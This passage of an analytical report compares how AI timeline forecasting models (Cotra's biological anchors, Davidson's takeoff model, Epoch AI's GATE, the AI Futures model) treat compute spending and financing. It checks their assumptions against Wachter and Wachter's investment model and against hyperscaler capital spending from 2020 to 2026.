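| Largest run in 2035 | $32 billion | $181 billion | No separate budget |
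| Largest run in 2040 | $181 billion | $542 billion | No separate budget |

Cotra lets one run cost up to 1% of frontier GDP (about $240 billion), while Davidson lets it cost up to 1% of GWP (about $1.1 trillion). This explains nearly all of the difference between their paths by mid-century. If Cotra's ceiling were also 1% of GWP, Cotra's path would level off in 2047 at about $2.1 trillion. Davidson's levels off in 2046 at almost exactly the same amount.

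Neither path allows for the time it takes to plan and build larger projects. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. If OpenAI's stock of computing kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2-fold a year, a trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

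Comparing that with the two paths requires converting the price of a cluster into the cost of a run. At the ratio of run cost to cluster price for the $38 billion data centre described earlier, a three-month run on a trillion-dollar cluster would cost about $68 billion. Davidson's path reaches that sum in mid-2030 and Cotra's in early 2037. If Epoch AI is right about lead times, a path that starts like Davidson's would end up closer to Cotra's by the mid-2030s.

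### How many years the spending rule is worth

Davidson compared his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with Cotra's, using the same assumptions about how much computation AGI needs. He defines AGI as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median date is 2043, and the median for biological anchors is 2053, according to the summary Open Philanthropy published.

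Davidson attributes about two years to faster growth in the share of world output spent on one training run, and about six to AI automation. Automation speeds up research and also enlarges the economy that pays for computation, so some of those six years are also an effect of spending, but he doesn't separate them out.

The two estimates are not a breakdown of the ten-year gap, because Davidson's model also includes delays that Cotra's lacks. It also lets developers compensate for a smaller training run by using more computation to run the trained AI. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, that option alone brings AGI forward by about five years.

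Budgets several times larger make a difference of only two years, partly because each dollar buys more effective compute over time. In the common figures, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and algorithms double in efficiency at the same pace, which are the rates Davidson reports for Cotra's model. Each dollar then buys about 1.7 times as much effective compute every year. A developer with a third of the budget can therefore match what the larger budget buys today by waiting two years, or less if its own budget is growing.

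Under these assumptions, Davidson's spending path leads Cotra's by at most about 2.9 years, reached at the level of effective compute his path attains in 2027, when the run's share hits its cap. The lead shrinks to about one year for the level Cotra's path reaches at its ceiling in 2042, then grows back to 2.6 years for the level her path reaches in 2050. Davidson's own estimate of two years falls in the middle of this range, though he started from different figures and expected wake-up later.

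Davidson also compares the models for fixed training requirements. If AGI takes 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, biological anchors gives 2043 and his model gives 2038. At 10³⁶ FLOP, the dates are 2050 and 2044. At 10³⁹ FLOP, he lists 2062 and 2050 but gives the difference as eight years instead of twelve, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. All these differences are somewhat understated, because the biological anchors dates are for transformative AI, which he treats as needing a tenth as much computation as AGI.

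Spending would matter much more if it also determined how fast algorithms improve. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this link in a forecast of AI's "time horizon", the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In that model, halving the growth of computation also halves the growth of the time horizon. If OpenAI's computing follows the company's own projection instead of the past trend, the model's forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time is seven years later. Cotra's rule and the hand calculation above assume that algorithms improve at a fixed pace whatever developers spend, so they may well understate how much a spending path can change the date.

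The forecasts for 2043 and 2053 are now out of date. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by the time Davidson published. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found it odd that Davidson's date was later than hers, even though his model adds a reason for progress to speed up. Alexander also thought in 2023 that Davidson's guess for wake-up, around 2034, already looked far too late.

Newer data have since moved the dates much further than the choice of spending rule did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computation and algorithms both progressed faster than Davidson had assumed. With updated inputs, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier than before. That shift is about five times the effect he attributed to spending. GATE's median settings give 2034.

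### Why some of Davidson's takeoffs last less than a year

The spending rule has a larger effect on the length of a takeoff, Davidson's term for the period between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do 100%. His median is about three years, but in a tenth of his simulations the takeoff lasts 0.8 years or less. He gives two main reasons for these very short takeoffs. In some, AI is already doing much of the research when the takeoff begins. In others, AI that can do all the tasks needs only a little more training than AI that can do 20% of them, and a developer can supply most of the extra training by using a larger share of the world's chips for one run.

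Suppose the more capable AI needs ten times as much effective compute, near the low end of the range Davidson considers plausible. After wake-up, the training run's share grows at 110% a year, world spending at 22%, FLOP per dollar at about 23% and algorithmic efficiency at 31%. These rates add up to 186% a year, so a tenfold increase takes 1.2 years. If the share has already reached its cap, the total is 76% and the same increase takes three years.

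Those times leave out AI's own contribution to research. A small contribution would be enough to cut 1.2 years to less than one, but cutting three years to less than one would take a very large speedup.

Cotra's rule has no share that can suddenly rise. With her rates for chips and algorithms, a tenfold increase in effective compute takes about two and a half years before spending reaches its ceiling and almost four years afterwards. It would be very hard to get a takeoff of under a year from her spending path, however small the step to more capable AI.

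When developers have room to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips, the remaining step in capability also tends to be small. If AGI is easy to train, developers reach the 20% mark early, while the largest run still uses few of the world's chips. The remaining distance to AGI must also be short, because the whole distance from today's models is short. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and a tenth of the simulations took half a year or less.

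On the common starting figures, the share can rise 20-fold, from 0.5% to 10%, and the tenfold step in the example needs only a fourfold rise. But developers may reach the 10% limit long before AI can automate 20% of tasks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading labs' compute is growing faster than the industry's as a whole, so their share is already rising.

Davidson's personal probability of a takeoff in under a year is about ten percentage points higher than the one from his simulations. The difference mostly reflects the possibility of a sudden jump in what AI can do, which the model can't represent, and has little to do with money.

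### How early investment produces 23% growth in 2027

GATE's forecast that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 depends directly on its planner's very large first-year spending. Potlogea and Ho list the scale of AI investment among the causes of the model's rapid growth. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year at about 30% automation, which requires a training run about 5,000 times as large as the largest at the start of 2025.

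Without the planner's burst of investment, GATE would have no boom in 2027, because the other spending rules take much longer to produce the 5,000-fold increase. If spending on the largest run stayed flat while chips and algorithms improved at GATE's starting rates, the increase would take until late 2035. It would take until mid-2032 if spending followed Cotra's path, and until mid-2030 on Davidson's path with an immediate wake-up. These dates are optimistic, since the calculation ignores the extra cost of buying chips quickly and the slowdown in GATE's research as algorithms approach their limit.

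Lower spending mostly postpones the boom. Potlogea and Ho tested this by adding the research wedge, the planner's doubts about full automation, and a third restriction that stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still passes 30% a year around the point of full automation.

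That result depends on GATE's account of how automation raises output, which the restrictions leave mostly unchanged. If robotics or slow adoption turns out to be the main obstacle, more early spending would bring the boom forward by much less.

### The AI Futures model fixes the growth of computation in advance

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sets the growth of computation more simply in its December 2025 model. The forecasters enter year-by-year paths for the leading AI company's computation and human workforce, with no rule for spending, and the model calculates how quickly AI takes over the company's research.

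In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that growth in both inputs slows over the course of the path. The forecasters see a significant chance that chip production, investment, recruitment or energy will soon limit growth.

This is a more cautious path than the group used for *AI 2027*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* had the world's stock of AI computing growing 2.25-fold a year until December 2027 and the leading company's share of it growing 1.5-fold a year, so that the company's computing grew 3.4-fold a year. Like Davidson's framework, it multiplied a world total by a share, but much more of its growth came from the total. In Davidson's framework, just after wake-up, higher world spending and cheaper chips together raise the computation the world buys only about 1.6-fold a year, while the largest training run's share triples.

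The change of path had a modest effect. The forecasters' main milestone in *AI 2027* was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers and work far faster than the best of them. With median settings, the older model predicted this milestone for January 2027, and the newer model predicts it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of this nearly five-year delay to slower growth in computation and the workforce combined, and about two years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the milestone.

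Because the path is fixed, AI progress in the model never leads to more chips. Like Cotra's rule, the model lacks the feedback from output that Davidson's framework and GATE include. The forecasters acknowledge that AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that leaving this out makes long takeoffs look too likely. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raises this to 60% by judgement, partly to correct for the omission.

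The group's 2026 updates did not change the path. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasters' median dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected. Faster growth in computation was not among the reasons.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes larger changes to the model. It now simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm helps only after a developer has trained an AI system with it. This makes takeoffs somewhat slower and lets users test policies that reduce the computation available for AI development. The new version can also use AI companies' revenue to estimate how close AI is to automating coding. It uses revenue only for that estimate, so a company that earns more than expected gets no additional chips.

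The AI Futures Project had not updated the path for computation since December 2025, although one of its forecasters had come to expect more investment in data centres. He thinks that modelling chip production realistically would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. The model still doesn't do this, so he manually sets a limit on the length of each simulated takeoff, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

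## Who pays: what each rule assumes about financing

The three rules contain no lenders, shareholders or company accounts, so an AI developer in these models can never run out of money. Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI have each commented, outside the equations, on the risk that real developers could.

### What the authors say about the money

Cotra discusses financing in her written argument, but her spending rule leaves it out. She counted the cash of large technology companies and guessed how much they could borrow, then used the result only to choose a doubling time for spending. The model includes a developer's willingness to pay but not its ability to raise the money, and a developer may be willing to spend $100 billion that it can't borrow.

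When a reader of her draft questioned the 1% ceiling, Cotra sketched a more detailed method for working out what a rational company should invest. It would estimate the economic gain from a transformative model, the part of that gain the developer would keep, and the size of the largest AI company over time. She didn't carry this out, but she guessed that companies were more likely to underinvest than overinvest, because the profits could be unprecedented while a shortage of capital might hold spending down.

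In a footnote to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson mentions two sources of money: reinvested revenue and outside investors. Reinvested revenue can't grow faster than sales for long, while investors can put money in before there are any sales and can also pull it out before then.

In an online discussion of his report, Davidson called the missing profit incentives "a significant weakness". He suggested that AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise the money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up.

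Davidson's results would change a great deal if the budget for the largest training run stopped growing at $5 billion. If that budget is $1 billion at wake-up and grows at 132% a year, it passes $5 billion after about 15 months. After that, effective compute would increase only through better chips and algorithms, at about 54% a year on Davidson's initial rates. At that pace, the 10,000-fold increase between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them would take 17 years, compared with about eight in his own estimate without AI automation. AI's help with research would shorten both periods, but a company that can't finance a larger run may also struggle to finance the research.

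Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that the model can't represent prices, wages or interest rates. It also can't show how a company might hold back a new system when it has few competitors or rush one out when it has many. Because the model has no prices, its planner assigns part of the world's output to making chips instead of buying them. A "dollar" in the model is therefore a unit of output, and nobody has to be repaid if the chips turn out to be a mistake.

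### The sums and the pools of money

The table compares each model's spending with a pool of money that might fund it, in approximate mid-2020s dollars. For Cotra's ceiling, it uses 2025 US GDP of $30.5 trillion, from Wachter and Wachter's National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). The cash flow is the combined amount that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle earned from operations in 2024, before paying for new buildings and equipment.

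| Spending in the model | Amount | Pool of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's ceiling for one training run | $305 billion | Cash flow of five large technology firms | roughly $470 billion |
| Davidson's ceiling for one training run | $1.1 trillion | Bonds and shares that US companies sell | roughly $2.2 trillion |
| Davidson's ceiling for world spending on computation | $11 trillion a year | The same | roughly $2.2 trillion |
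| GATE's AI investment in 2025 | $25 trillion | Gross world saving | about $30 trillion |

The five firms could not have paid for a run at Cotra's ceiling with the cash left after their 2024 spending on buildings and equipment, even if they had pooled it and paid their shareholders nothing. According to Wachter and Wachter, that spending came to $226 billion, which left about $244 billion. The firms' combined earnings before that spending appear large enough to cover the ceiling, but none of them earned more than about $125 billion.

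The more serious difficulty is that Cotra's rule counts only the use of the chips during one run, but somebody has to buy them. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier costs nearly 15 times as much as a three-month run on it. At that ratio, a $305 billion run needs a site costing about $4.5 trillion. All private investment in the United States, including housing, was about $5.4 trillion in 2025. If the run lasted a full year, it could use a much smaller site costing about $1.1 trillion.

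A developer could avoid the purchase by renting the chips, but then the owner has to finance them and will want customers for the years after the run. Cotra's ceiling therefore seems to require a large market for other uses of AI, which she doesn't mention in her rule. Without that market, the developer would have to pay most of the cost of the site to do the run, and would need several times as much money as the rule implies.

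Davidson's ceilings are further beyond what today's markets could finance. A single training run could cost half of what US companies raise in a year by selling bonds and shares, and world spending on computation could reach five times the full amount. These ratios understate the gap, because companies use much of the money from new bonds to repay old ones. If world spending on computation starts at $200 billion in 2025 and grows at 22% a year, by about 2036 it will equal what US companies now raise in a year.

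However, the economy in Davidson's model would reach those ceilings only after AI had taken over much of the world's work. He based the 10% limit on what employers now pay in wages, and customers could cover the cost of the chips by paying AI companies even a modest part of that sum. Outside money matters most in the first years after wake-up, when the budget of the largest training run grows fastest and AI can do only a small share of tasks.

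The planner's $25 trillion is less than gross world saving, but on GATE's default values almost all of that saving goes into replacing buildings, roads and machines as they wear out. If the planner took all $25 trillion from saving, the stock of this capital would shrink by more than 5% in one year. No bond market could redirect that much money. The sum is also fifty times the $500 billion that Potlogea and Ho give for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

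### Four financial shocks

Actual investment would probably fall if revenue from AI fell far short of expectations, if the cost of capital (the return that investors and lenders require) doubled, if lenders stopped lending to AI companies altogether, or if those companies kept only a tenth of the value their products create. The table shows how each of these changes would affect spending in the three models.

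| Shock | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue disappoints | No change | No change | No change, though the planner can have doubts from the start |
| Cost of capital doubles | No change | No change | No direct equivalent, but a higher discount rate lowers investment |
| Lenders withdraw | No change | No change | No change |
| AI firms capture a tenth of the value | No change | No change | No direct equivalent, but a research wedge of 10 discourages research |

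Users of Cotra's or Davidson's model can account for any of these shocks by entering slower growth in spending, but they have to estimate the slowdown themselves because the model doesn't calculate it.

In Davidson's model, neither the wake-up trigger nor the size of the simulated economy depends on what AI companies earn, so weak sales alone don't change them. Wake-up comes later only if sales are weak because AI is less capable than expected.

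GATE has no sales that could fall short of expectations. The nearest substitute is the optional version in which the planner doubts that AI will ever do every task. This doubt lowers spending from the first year, as investors' caution might. The version can't represent investors who start out confident and later become doubtful, because the planner's doubts always turn out to be wrong in the simulation.

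**A higher cost of capital.** Raising GATE's discount rate from 5% to 10% doubles the return the planner requires when consumption is flat. In a boom where consumption grows by 20% a year, the same change raises the required return only from 34% to 39%.

A higher discount rate also discourages every kind of investment, so it can't reproduce investors becoming nervous about AI in particular and moving money from chips into housing or power stations.

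A tax on computing hardware, one of the policies *GATE* suggests simulating, would be a better substitute. In the model, about 30% of chips wear out each year, so an investor who requires a 15% return needs a chip to earn 45% of its price annually. If the required return doubles to 30%, the chip has to earn 60%. A tax of one-third on the purchase price would have the same effect on the buyer without changing the cost of other investments. However, it would not capture the fact that expensive capital hurts projects with distant payoffs more than projects that pay off quickly.

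If lenders withdraw and a company can't borrow at any interest rate, its spending is limited, and changing a discount rate can't represent that limit. GATE users can cap the size of the largest training run, but this doesn't limit how many chips the planner can buy for running AI.

The shock would undermine Cotra's reasoning for her spending path. She expected borrowing to supply $100 billion to $500 billion of a company's budget for a transformative project in 2040. If the company had only $100 billion of its own cash, and the final run still took a fifth of the budget as in her estimate, the run would cost $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $20 billion by 2040 implies doubling every three and a half years. Under her rule, spending doubles every two years and reaches $20 billion by 2034.

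The effect on Davidson's largest training run would depend on who trains it. A company that owns many data centres could move chips from other work to the run without borrowing. A start-up that rents its chips would have to pay more rent, and if it relied on loans, it might have to shrink the run. Davidson's rule uses the same growth rate for the run's share of computation in both cases.

Davidson himself raised the danger that AI companies would keep only a small share of the value they create. On his figures, a tenth might be enough to pay for the world's computation, but only if customers adopted AI quickly. At wake-up, AI could automate work worth about $3 trillion a year. If customers used it for all of that work, a tenth of the value would be $300 billion a year, which would cover world spending on computation of $200 billion. If they used it for only half of the work, the companies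 would receive $150 billion and would need outside money immediately.

GATE's research wedge partly substitutes for this shock, because it makes the planner undervalue only research. An AI company that kept a tenth of the value of its products would have less reason both to fund research and to buy chips.

### A model in which investment has to pay off

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction from the three rules, starting with what large technology companies are spending and asking how productive AI would have to become to justify it. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan works at the investment firm Point72.

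Their economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. AI firms keep adding capital, mainly chips and data centres, until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. If firms don't expect productivity to change further, the stock of capital they want is:

K = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

Here z is the productivity of the AI sector, and α is the share of its output that pays for capital, which the paper sets at one-third. The depreciation rate δ is 25%. The required return r is 15% a year, a figure from the investment company Vanguard, which considers rates from 10% to 25% plausible. For capital outside AI, the required return is 5%.

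In this formula, the capital firms want rises in proportion to productivity. If AI firms want three times as much capital as before and their financing costs haven't changed, they must believe their productivity has tripled, so their spending shows how large a boom they expect.

The calculation begins in 2022, when the five firms spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment. If this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. Wachter and Wachter then add up actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. They assume that firms expand to the new level in the first year and afterwards only replace what wears out. If productivity rises by a factor B, total spending over the four years is:

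620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × B) = 2,452

The terms in the brackets are the first year's replacement, the expansion, and three more years of replacement at the new level. Solving for B gives 2.69, the paper's 2.7-fold boom. The boom applies only to the AI sector, which in the model is about 3% of the economy beforehand.

About three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending. The 2026 figure comes mostly from company guidance, but the $1,090 billion for 2027 is the paper's own estimate, since no firm had published a target for that year. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the implied boom would be 2.4-fold. However, the starting figure for the 2022 stock of AI capital may be too high, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and other investment unrelated to AI. With a smaller starting stock, the boom needed to explain the later spending would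 be larger.

The 2.7-fold figure is the same whether investors require a 10% or 25% return, because the required return cancels out of the calculation if it is the same before and after the boom.

According to Wachter and Wachter, the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter said that the firms' earnings would have to rise by roughly as much as their productivity, and that this should happen by 2030. She thought a threefold rise was not unusual for a single listed company, but rare for so many large ones at once.

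The Wachters infer the risk of bankruptcy from the size of the spending, and their equations include no debt or default. They say that if managers have overestimated the boom, investments would lose money, share prices would fall, and companies would miss interest payments and perhaps go bankrupt. The model also leaves out a government rescue. On the call, Jessica Wachter said she hoped there wouldn't be one, because it would distort companies' incentives.

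Unlike the three rules, this model responds to most of the four shocks. The percentages below follow from the formula for firms' desired capital.

| Shock | Change in the capital that AI firms want |
|---|---|
| The 2.7-fold boom turns out not to exist | −63% |
| The required return doubles from 15% to 30% | −38% |
| Firms keep a tenth of the earnings they expected | −97% |
| Lenders withdraw | No change |

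In the first case, firms would own so much surplus capital that they could stop buying for about three and a half years while it wore out. Doubling the cost of capital has a smaller effect, because depreciation already makes up most of the yearly cost of a chip. The third result is so severe partly because firms in the model consider only the profit on the last dollar invested. A company that feared losing its other business to a rival might keep spending.

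The last row shows the weakness this model shares with the other three. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors worldwide will supply any amount of money at the required return, so firms can always raise it if they expect to earn 15%. The model doesn't allow for a bank refusing to lend more to a heavily indebted company.

The Wachters give AI a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years after 2027. This chance alone raises the capital that firms want in 2028 from $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion, before anyone knows whether a second boom will come. Investors who think further progress is possible therefore have reason to spend ahead of it, as they do in GATE.

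If neither boom arrives, yearly investment settles at $441 billion, less than half the 2027 estimate. Although the first boom was real, firms have finished expanding and need only replace old equipment. If both arrive, investment settles at about $3.2 trillion. Spending can't halve like this when its path depends on the date, nor can it in Davidson's model, where growth rates stay high after wake-up until spending reaches its caps.

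The method assumes that firms invest sensibly, so their spending can be evidence of what managers believe, but not of whether they are right. Jessica Wachter accepted this on the call with The Capitol Forum, and added that large American companies have on the whole allocated capital well over the past twenty years. Her interviewer disagreed and pointed to Meta's record of failed projects outside its acquisitions.

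Rivalry is another reason to be careful with the 2.7 figure. If each of the five firms expects to win most of the same market, their combined spending is too high for the market that will exist. The Wachters tested this by treating each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied boom then ranges from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so the spending still requires strong beliefs. But these are beliefs about beating rivals as well as about AI, and at most one of the five firms can be the sole survivor.

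In the paper's last step, the prospect of further AI booms raises the cost of capital, which is the return that investors require. Shares in AI companies would pay off most in a boom, when people are already getting richer and need the money least, so investors want a higher average return for holding them. Investors who expect to be richer also have less reason to save, which pushes up interest rates in general.

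If investors are moderately averse to risk, the return on a risk-free loan rises by about half a percentage point, and the extra return on shares by about three points. The paper's abstract gives these figures without mentioning that they come from a limiting case in which AI has taken over nearly the whole economy. The extra return on shares rises by only 0.03 points when AI is 8% of output, and by about 0.6 points even when it is 39%.

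The first part of the paper holds the required return fixed, so the results of this part don't affect it. If the required return had risen by the full three and a half points between 2022 and 2027, firms would have needed to expect a boom of about 3.05-fold to justify the same spending. That correction is fairly small, and in this model errors about future earnings matter far more than plausible changes in financing costs.

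### The case for leaving financing out

A forecaster could reasonably answer that investments with very high returns tend to attract funding. If banks won't lend, a company can sell shares. If shareholders lose patience, a richer company can buy the developer, or a government can step in. A model that covers decades doesn't need to predict which of these will happen, and trying to would add many doubtful assumptions about credit markets. Epoch AI chose a planner partly to avoid such assumptions.

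Wachter and Wachter consider American railways the closest historical parallel to the AI build-out. The network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and kept growing until 1916, despite financial panics in 1873 and 1893 that bankrupted many railway companies. A forecast of track mileage for 1890 could have ignored the panic of 1873 and still been about right, although investors at the time had to take the panic into account.

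The defence depends on investors expecting high returns, and their expectations are hard to determine. *Finance and AI timelines*, written when the chip company Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion, accepts that investors might keep funding AI for a speculative payoff as long as the technology improves. But it argues that share prices at the time implied a technology about as transformative as the search engine. On that view, funding could run out well before AI became capable enough to justify the larger sums in these models.

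The Wachters find more optimism in the share prices of May 2026. Large American companies paid dividends of about 1% of their share price, so if investors require a return of 8% after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. However, if investors required only 5%, the same prices would imply growth of only 4%.

Even if the money eventually arrives, the delay matters more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose a credit crisis freezes spending on the largest run for two years, while chips and algorithms keep improving. Until spending reaches its ceiling, the freeze delays any given level of effective compute by about nine months at Cotra's rates. Her forecast covers most of a century and is uncertain by decades, so leaving out credit crises changes it very little.

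Davidson forecasts a much shorter period. At his rates after wake-up, effective compute grows tenfold in 1.2 years while the largest run's share of computation is still rising. If the two-year freeze began at wake-up, the same growth would take 2.7 years, so a takeoff that depended on a quick burst of spending would last more than twice as long.

The defence is weakest for GATE, because its planner commits about $25 trillion, or a quarter of world output, in the first year. New investment funds, government programmes and mergers could redirect a great deal of money towards AI over a decade, but not that much in one year.

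## What AI spending from 2020 to 2026 shows about the three rules

By mid-2026 the most expensive known training run had cost about a third of what Cotra's rule gives for that year. World investment in AI computing had grown more than twice as fast since 2023 as Davidson's rule allows. That investment was still below 1% of GWP, whereas GATE's planner chooses 15% to 24%. Davidson's forecast of how fast the cost of the largest run would grow came closest, but for the wrong reasons.

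### The cost of the largest run

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses it to track the record cost of a training run in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's early estimate for GPT-4 was about $50 million, which would put the record near $500 million.

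These estimates cover energy and the hardware used up during the run, so they measure almost exactly what Cotra meant by willingness to spend. Her rule gives $1 billion for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2026, or about $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion in 2023 dollars. The 2026 figure is too high by a factor of about three. The path forecast by the tournament's superforecasters gives about $40 million, which is too low by a factor of twelve.

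The true gap for Cotra is probably smaller, because the database covers only some models and has little on the leading companies' unpublished runs since early 2025. Company budgets allow a second estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final runs of the models it released. OpenAI's total computing bill was about $16 billion in 2025, and its president expected $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of each bill went to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, those runs cost $0.8 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in 2026. A single run that took half of the 2026 total would cost $1.25 billion, which is close to Cotra's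 figure. These fractions are assumptions, so the estimate makes her figure plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Comparing Cotra's $1 billion with total development cost would lead to the opposite verdict, since OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 is already five times as much. Cotra expected a whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. The shares that Denain and Wu report imply multiples of about 4 for the Chinese developer MiniMax, 8 for its rival Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI, counting computation but not salaries. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that research staff make up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a leading model, so including salaries probably puts the multiple for a company like OpenAI above Cotra's range.

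Cotra's growth rate looks too low. The record rose tenfold in a little over three years, so it doubled about once a year. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) had found an even faster pace for the largest models. Cotra expected rapid growth before 2025 and slower growth afterwards, and less than two years of that second period have passed. But if the record keeps doubling every year from $500 million, it will overtake her projection around 2030.

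### World investment against a three-year doubling

Under Davidson's rule, world spending on computation grows at about 20% a year until 2030 and 22% after wake-up. The closest long data series is capital spending by the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The table compares the yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* with a path that starts from the same 2020 figure and grows at 22% a year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 total is partly a forecast.

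| Year | Capital spending | Change on the year | Path growing at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | | 97 |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | 121 |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | 151 |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 188 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 234 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 291 |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% | 363 |

In 2024 total spending was within 3% of the path implied by Davidson's growth rate, and a reviewer could reasonably have called the rate accurate. By 2026 spending was more than double that path. From 2023 to 2026 it grew at an instantaneous rate of 54% a year, doubling every 15 months. Davidson had said growth above 40% would surprise him.

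Company reports for most of 2026 support the high figure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter list for Oracle gives roughly $800 billion for the five firms, a little over twice the $381 billion they spent in 2025.

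Capital spending is a rough measure of AI computing. In the third quarter, about a third of Amazon's capital spending went to businesses other than its cloud division. About 35% of Alphabet's technical investment paid for data-centre buildings, which last from 7 to 40 years, while the company expects servers to last six. The totals also leave out private companies and most of Asia. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adds these and subtracts what the American hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, treating nearly all the growth since then as AI spending. It estimates about $1 trillion worldwide for 2026.

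None of these corrections would bring growth down to 22%. The same subtraction applied to the table leaves $82 billion for AI in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and $618 billion in 2026, more than sevenfold growth in two years. This overstates growth because some of the spending in 2022 was already for AI. Hyperscaler spending also slightly overstates world growth, because the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

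Davidson's dollars are closer to a count of chips at constant prices, so actual spending could grow faster than his measure if buyers paid more for each chip. In 2025, the increase in spending came mostly from buying more computing capacity, not from higher prices. Epoch AI estimates that the world installed 2.7 times as much new capacity that year as in 2024, while Davidson's rates after wake-up give about 1.6 times, including gains from better chips. Higher prices explain more of the spending in 2026, since the hourly rent of AI chips has risen by about 30%.

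His rule could still turn out about right over a longer period. Vanguard reports an analysts' consensus that spending will level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Average growth from 2023 to 2030 would then be 29%, or a doubling every 2.4 years. But Goldman Sachs' strategists consider the consensus for 2027 too low, and all four companies that Fitzgerald follows plan to spend more that year.

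Davidson's forecast was more accurate for the cost of the largest training run, which he expected to rise from about $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030. That path reaches about $200 million in 2026, which is too low by a factor of two or three. His growth rate of 75% is close to the observed 69%, but he expected 20 percentage points to come from growth in world spending and 55 from the run's rising share of the world's chips. Since 2023, world spending has contributed about 54 points and the rising share about 15, so developers have enlarged their runs mainly because the world bought far more chips.

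Much of the room for a sudden jump therefore remains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, counting chips used for all purposes. On the same assumptions as before, OpenAI's final training runs used about 0.6% of the world's computing. A developer could raise that share about 16-fold before one run reached Davidson's 10% cap.

### Whether spending sped up before the 6% trigger

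Hyperscaler spending rose above its earlier trend in 2025, after strong growth in 2024. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) dates the start of the boom to 2023. By Davidson's measures, AI was far from able to automate 6% of cognitive tasks in any of those years.

Davidson's best-guess curve puts 6% at a training run of roughly 5 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. The largest run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure *GATE* uses. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that run would count as about 1.2 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP, still about 400 times smaller than Davidson's figure.

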